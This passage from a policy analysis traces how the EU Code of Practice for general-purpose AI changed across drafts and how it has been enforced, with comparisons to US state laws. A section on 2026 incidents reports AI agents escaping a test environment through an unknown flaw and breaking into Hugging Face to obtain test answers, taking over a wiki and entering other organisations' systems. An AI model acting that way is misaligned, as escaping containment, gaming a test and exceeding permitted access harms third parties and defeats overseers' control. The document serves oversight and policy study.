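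Some indicators survived in another form. One had called for larger companies to appoint a chief risk officer. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues instead set out conditions, and a company that meets all of them is presumed to have allocated responsibilities properly. One condition is that an executive who does not also run research or product development supports and monitors the company's risk management. The conditions have a clearer legal effect than the indicator did, because a company that doesn't meet them all must show that its own arrangement works.

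For the quality of testing and safeguards, the final text relies heavily on three terms defined in its glossary:

- "Best practice" is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate the risks at a given time.
- "State of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

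On its own, the word "appropriate" would let a provider settle for best practice, which is whatever the providers themselves accept. Careless testing could then qualify if all of them tested that way. A recital limits this by stating that appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A provider may also use the word "necessary" to object that an expensive test would add nothing.

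The drafters also changed who decides what is state of the art. The second draft referred to the majority of AI safety researchers, and the third to industry consensus or AI Office guidance. The final definition does not name any group. This is stricter than the third draft in one way, because companies can no longer set the standard by agreeing among themselves. But both drafts expressly ruled out evaluation methods that the AI Office listed as inadequate, and the final definition does not. To rule out such methods now, the AI Office would have to rely on the general rule that signatories read the Code in line with its guidance.

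Enforcing such a standard takes expertise. The provider of the biology model might, for example, test it with an old set of questions on which all recent models score nearly full marks. The test can no longer distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Under Measure 10.1, the AI Office can ask the provider to justify its choice of method. Officials would then have to show, using published research or other companies' reports, that better tests existed, and the provider's specialists would answer in detail. The second draft would have made this easier for officials, because it listed "saturated benchmarks" like this one as an example of what is not state of the art.

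The AI Office could do little to press such a case at first. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls, started only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

A flexible standard has an advantage in a field where a good test can become useless within a year. The European Commission reported that, when the third draft came out, the chairs stressed the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility. Dropping the targets for engineering hours and state-of-the-art tests did little harm, because the hours target measured the wrong thing and the test target depended on the same judgement that officials must make now.

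The simple counts are a greater loss. The share of evaluations re-run on time and the share of results reported with their uncertainty, for which the target was also 100%, would have let a small office compare companies and see which were falling behind. The drafters could have kept a few of these counts as figures to report, without targets. The final text contains plenty of deadlines and minimum periods, so they had no general objection to numbers. Because the indicators were never binding, removing them did not release any company from a duty, but it made several duties harder to check.

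### Reviews of the Framework

A review of adherence checks whether a provider is following its Framework, and a review of adequacy checks whether that Framework is still suitable for the provider's newer models.

The first draft required one annual assessment of both, which the provider would present to its board. The drafters did not yet know what questions the assessment should answer or how to define adequacy.

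The second draft resolved these questions and required more frequent assessments. Providers would assess the adequacy of their Framework at least every six months, and within four weeks of notifying the AI Office of a new model with systemic risk. Six months after releasing a model, they would also assess their adherence to the Framework, checking, for example, whether they had put the promised safeguards in place after release and whether the Model Report had revealed risks that the Framework missed. They would send the AI Office the adequacy assessment within five business days.

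Many stakeholders, particularly providers, complained that this required too much paperwork for the safety it added. They objected most to the adherence assessment and to the fixed intervals, and wanted material changes to trigger reviews instead. The third draft largely accommodated them. It removed the separate adherence assessment and required a review of the Framework only every 12 months, or earlier if the provider learned of material changes that could significantly undermine the Framework. Past lapses would have come up mainly in updates to Model Reports, which had to include an assessment of whether the provider had adhered to the Framework for that model.

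| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of adequacy | Every year | Every six months | Every 12 months, or after material changes | Every 12 months, or sooner if undermined |
| Review of past adherence | Every year | Six months after release | Only in Model Report updates | Every 12 months, or sooner if undermined |
| Separate assessment of each new model during development | No | No | Yes | No |
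| Does the board receive the review? | Yes | Yes | Yes, within five business days | Not specified in the measure |
| Does the AI Office receive it without asking? | No | Adequacy only | Adequacy only | No |

Measure 1.3 of the final text restores the adherence review and makes it more specific. A provider must list every instance in which it did not follow its Framework since the last review, with the reasons. If there is a risk of further lapses, it must also draw up a plan to prevent them. The provider must carry out the review early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or its own adherence, "has been or will be materially undermined", for example by a serious incident or a change in how it develops models. These rules are stricter than the third draft's. They are looser than the second draft's on how often providers must review adequacy, but the early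 trigger partly makes up for this.

The weakness of these reviews is that nobody outside the company automatically sees the results. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to the Framework and its updates but does not mention the reviews. For example, a company might commit in its Framework to a security check before contractors get access to a new model, then skip the check to save time. The company must record this in its next review. But if it responds by doing the check properly in future, it has no need to change the Framework, so the AI Office receives nothing. Officials can ask for evidence that the company followed the Code, but they would have to think to ask. Keeping reviews internal may make reviewers more candid, though they can't be sure that officials will never request the reviews.

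The final text also dropped an assessment that only the third draft had contained. Within four weeks of notifying the AI Office that a model had reached or would reach the systemic-risk threshold, a provider would have prepared an assessment specific to that model. It would have covered:

- how the provider intended to develop the model;
- the risks it had identified and any results it already had;
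- forecasts of the model's capabilities and of the risk tier it would reach;
- the tests and safeguards it had planned;
- any risks that might arise during development.

The AI Office would have received this within five business days of its approval, often long before release. If significant risks arose during development, the provider would have updated the assessment at certain milestones, unless it had completed one in the previous 12 weeks. The draft's examples of such risks included a model that could steal its own weights and one that made the provider's researchers five times as productive.

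Officials could have seen the forecast and planned tests for the biology model, not only the general Framework, while the company still had time to improve them. The drafters had said they expected to streamline the reviews further, and dropping this assessment was presumably part of that. Dropping it reduced protection more than the change from six months to twelve did, because an early warning is more useful than a second review of a general policy.

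### Whistleblowers

A company may leave an embarrassing lapse out of its own review. Usually only its employees would notice, and many will keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for speaking up.

The first draft covered whistleblower protection in a single sentence. Signatories would set up whistleblowing channels, give "appropriate whistleblowing protections to covered persons and activities", and tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if one existed.

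Various stakeholders wanted the Code to repeat the main duties in the EU's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937. Commitment 18 of the second draft did so for companies with more than 50 employees. They would need secure channels for written and oral reports, and an impartial person or department to acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. They would also have to protect whistleblowers from dismissal, demotion and harassment. Most of these duties were already law.

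Other stakeholders then worried that a summary of the directive might diverge from it and create legal ambiguity. In the third draft, the drafters replaced the summary with what they called a "modest" requirement. Signatories would not retaliate against "any worker" who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks, and at least once a year they would tell workers about the mailbox, if it existed. This commitment was much shorter but in some ways broader, because it applied to companies of every size and protected reports about risks whether or not anyone had broken the law.

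The final text has no separate commitment on whistleblowers. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and lists seven examples of what indicates one, joined by "and/or". The last two are informing workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks. Although non-retaliation is only an example, it is worded broadly. It covers anyone who obtained the information through work for the company, and it counts lawsuits, poor evaluations and a hostile work environment as retaliation.

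If a company dismissed an engineer for telling the AI Office that the biology model's filter is much weaker than the Model Report claims, the dismissal would have been a plain breach of the Code under the third draft. Under the final text, the AI Office would have to argue that a company that punishes whistleblowers is not promoting a healthy risk culture. That is a good argument, but the company could reply that its staff surveys are positive and that people use its internal reporting channels, both of which are also on the list. The change therefore reduced the protection that the Code itself offers.

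#### What the directive guarantees anyway

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act, and a recital in the final text confirms that Measure 8.3 does not affect these protections. The directive protects people who report breaches they learn of through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former employees, if they have reasonable grounds to believe their report is true. It covers reasonable suspicions as well as proven breaches. The directive's 50-worker threshold applies to the duty to set up internal reporting channels, not to the ban on retaliation.

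The directive protects the dismissed engineer better than any version of the Code. It lets the engineer go to court, where the employer must prove that it had other, justified reasons for the dismissal, whereas the Code gives individuals no such claim.

The directive still leaves gaps that the third draft's commitment would have narrowed:

- **It protects reports of breaches, not of risks as such.** An engineer who thinks that the company's limit for acceptable risk is too high, although the company follows every rule, may not be covered. Many warnings will amount to a suspected breach of Article 55, but not all.
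- **It works through the national laws of the member states.** A researcher employed in California may be unable to rely on it, and much of the most advanced development takes place there. The third draft's commitment had no geographical limit.
- **Article 87 began to apply only on 2 August 2026**, a year after the duties of general-purpose AI providers. During that year, someone who reported a breach of the AI Act alone could not rely on the article. The directive helped only if the same facts also breached a law it already covered, such as data protection rules.

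The AI Office opened its own channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. All three drafts would have required signatories to tell their staff about it, but the final text does not.

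## What companies and the AI Office have done under the final text

Signatories have been expected to follow the final text since August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking the AI Act rules behind it, and after that it has mostly asked questions. There is still some evidence from this period on whether the disputed wording matters, but many of the most relevant documents go only to the AI Office.

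### Who signed and who refused

Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. By September 2026, the list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had become shorter. It named 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic. Accexible, which was on the list in April 2026, was missing in September. The page gives no reasons for such changes.

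The safety chapter probably applies to only a minority of the 21 companies. Several, such as Pleias and LINAGORA, are small developers whose models are unlikely to reach the computing threshold.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* quotes the company's statement that it supports AI safety but considers other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "an over-reach". xAI therefore accepted the chapter with the heaviest duties and rejected the two that apply to every provider.

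Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. It argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path, according to Euronews. Meta had already called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and the cuts made after that draft did not change its position. The first list of signatories contained no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list in September 2026. Not signing the Code does not exempt any of these companies from Article 55.

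Nearly all the leading Western developers signed the Code, but nobody can say whether fewer would have signed a stricter text. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently, which will require interpreting terms such as "adequate" and "materially".

### When enforcement began

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on schedule a year later, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

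The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, delayed other parts of the Act but not this one. For example, the original Act required some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights from August 2026. That duty now applies from 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Under Article 111 of the Act, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This further weakens the similarity rule described earlier, because a provider that releases an upgrade in 2026 may be able to skip external evaluation by comparing the upgrade with a model from early 2025 that doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements until 2027.

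### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative".

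Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

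She did not name the recipients. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request receives a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

The question about evaluators' access concerns one of the vaguest duties in the final text, which requires "adequate" access but does not define the term. If several companies have answered, officials can now compare their answers and tell the company that gives evaluators the least access that it is not adequate.

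The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It gives a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, on dividing up these responsibilities, but covers Measure 8.3, on risk culture, in less depth. This is unfortunate for whistleblowers, because the drafters had reduced their protection to two examples in Measure 8.3.

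### Did the Code ask for anything new?

Many companies already had safety policies and published test results before the Code existed, so a signatory that does these things today may not be doing them because of the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) provides a baseline by comparing the third draft's safety commitments with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

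This makes it harder to argue that the third draft as a whole was far from industry practice. But a passage can be relevant without showing that a company does what the draft required, and the study did not try to assess legal compliance. For example, a company that writes that it "works with outside experts" has said something relevant to external evaluation, even if it invites them only when it chooses. The Code could mostly make practice more regular, by turning things that some companies did for some models into duties that apply to every signatory and every covered model.

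The study also looked only at what companies had written down. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the assessment of twelve policies mentioned earlier, scored their quality at 8% to 35% against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria differ from the Code's, so a low score doesn't show a breach, but the scores do show that publication is little evidence of a policy's quality.

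### What can be checked from outside

Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A company's account of its own compliance is useful mainly because others can later hold the company to it. Independent evidence is patchy, and for several duties outsiders can't tell whether a company did nothing or did the work and told only the AI Office.

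| Duty in the final text | What is public | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Leading developers have published safety policies | Whether the AI Office's copy contains more |
| Summary of the Model Report | Model cards and system cards are common | Whether a missing summary is a breach or the provider judged it unnecessary |
| External evaluation before release | Companies and evaluators describe some tests | Whether outsiders tested for every risk that required it |
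| Similarity exemption | No known case of a provider invoking it | Whether providers have used it in their Model Reports |
| Serious incidents | A few reports, confirmed by the Commission | When the provider filed them and what they contain |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the few models for which outsiders can compare an evaluation with the Code's standard. Anthropic released it in September 2025, after signing the Code. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with the model before its release, while under Appendix 3.4 at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. This alone doesn't prove a breach, because 20 days is not a strict minimum, other evaluators may have had longer, and Anthropic may have considered the model similar to an earlier one for some risks.

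The similarity exemption is the hardest to check, because a provider that uses it has to justify doing so only to the AI Office and doesn't have to publish a summary that might reveal it.

Even the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which the think tank The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The newsletter also reports criticism within the EU of the pace of enforcement and the resources given to it.

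### The incidents of 2026

The incident reporting rules have had the hardest test so far. In the summer of 2026, several companies' AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) turned out to have entered or misused other organisations' computer systems.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's cybersecurity test in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Around 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

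| Incident | How the public learned of it | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes, date not public |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Outside researchers | News reports conflict |
| OpenAI's agents target the software registry RubyGems | Outside researchers | No formal report by 18 September |
| Anthropic's Claude enters three organisations' systems | Anthropic | Not publicly known |
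| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | *The Wall Street Journal* | Not publicly known |

OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on the wiki, a dormant German-language site, for two months and produced about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report on the incident but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both articles appear to draw on the same Commission remarks, in which the spokesperson warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The Next Web's account is more specific, but the conflict between the two has not been resolved.

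The missing date matters because the Code's deadlines run from the day a provider learns that its model was involved. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything in public. If OpenAI reported the takeover to the AI Office within five days of finding out, it met even the shorter deadline for cybersecurity breaches. If it waited until the story was public, it probably missed that deadline, provided the takeover counts as such a breach. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown any measurable harm.

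The RubyGems case shows why the distinction between an incident and a near miss matters. Independent researchers alleged that the agents had tried in May to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. If OpenAI is right, it had nothing to report. If the agents tried to exploit the flaw and failed, this was probably a near miss, which OpenAI would have had to report under the first draft but not under the final text. Only a successful break-in would clearly have started the five-day period. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly, since it reported the most serious case and not this one.

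OpenAI's late report of an incident in Australia shows why early, incomplete reports are useful. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how the company discovered that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and took a month to tell the government. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The staged reports in the final text are meant to prevent this kind of delay.

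#### Outside investigations

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident.

The final text requires providers to analyse the root cause of an incident themselves and doesn't require an independent investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, identifies this as a gap in the EU rules, along with the lack of any duty to share lessons routinely with other developers. It recommends, among other measures, mandatory reports of near misses and independent investigations of the most serious cases.

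#### Towards formal proceedings

In October 2026, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. It had judged the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

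Some news reports went further than the Commission and called this an investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet publicly found that either company broke the rules.

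A case would have to overcome two legal obstacles. One is that the Act may not cover what happened. It exempts research, and both companies' incidents occurred during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal model that it never released. How the Code treats models that stay inside a company is uncertain. This looked like a technical matter in 2025, but it could now help decide the first major case.

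The other obstacle is the definition of a serious incident. Bastians and Herbosch think OpenAI had to report the attack, while Fischer and Presta consider this unclear because it caused no death, injury or other harm that plainly fits the Act's definition. They add that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding. OpenAI had signed the Code, which has an explicit category for such breaches, so it would be harder for OpenAI than for a non-signatory to argue that it didn't have to report the attack.

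### Do US state laws now require what the Code dropped?

Most signatories with frontier models are American, and three US states have passed laws on the same subjects. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

California's publication requirement is stricter than the final text's. A developer that exceeds the law's computing threshold and has more than $500 million in revenue must publish a framework and a transparency report for each model it releases, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. It must do so even if it considers publication unnecessary. The RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish their frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

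But according to the California Legislature's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these documents. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Code's final text, by contrast, has detailed rules on what a company must assess but weak ones on what it must publish. For a large company subject to both, California's law partly makes up for the weakening of the Code's publication rules. It doesn't address concerns about discrimination or intimate images, because such harms would rarely meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

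California also receives some information about models that companies use only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The first draft of the Code would have required a Model Report for such models, but the final text does not. But California's summaries are confidential, and their value depends on the quality of the assessments.

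The state laws require faster incident reporting than the Code in some cases, but they cover far fewer kinds of incident. New York and Illinois will give companies 72 hours to report. Fischer and Presta note that California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

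According to Mission Local, a California official told a hearing in August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The company did report the attack in the EU. It may have done so out of caution, but the broader wording of Commitment 9 gave it a reason to. None of the state laws restores the first draft's general duty to report near misses.

| What the Code reduced or dropped | US state laws |
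|---|---|
| Unconditional publication of the Framework | Required in California, and in New York from 2027 |
| Reports on models used only internally | Confidential summaries in California |
| Reports of near misses | No general duty |
| Assessment of large-scale discrimination | Not covered as such |
| Regulator automatically sees a review of the Framework | Independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |

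Illinois goes further in one respect than any of the four texts of the Code, by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Code's final text, a company reviews its own adherence to its Framework and need not send the AI Office the result. An audit does not replace external evaluation, because an auditor may confirm that a company ran all the tests it promised without finding out whether a new model can help someone make a virus.

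California's lawmakers also cut back their bill before passing it. They limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Legislature. An employee in California who warns about a dangerous model may now have better protection under state law than under the Code. Contractors would have been better served by the commitment in the Code's third draft, which covered "any worker".
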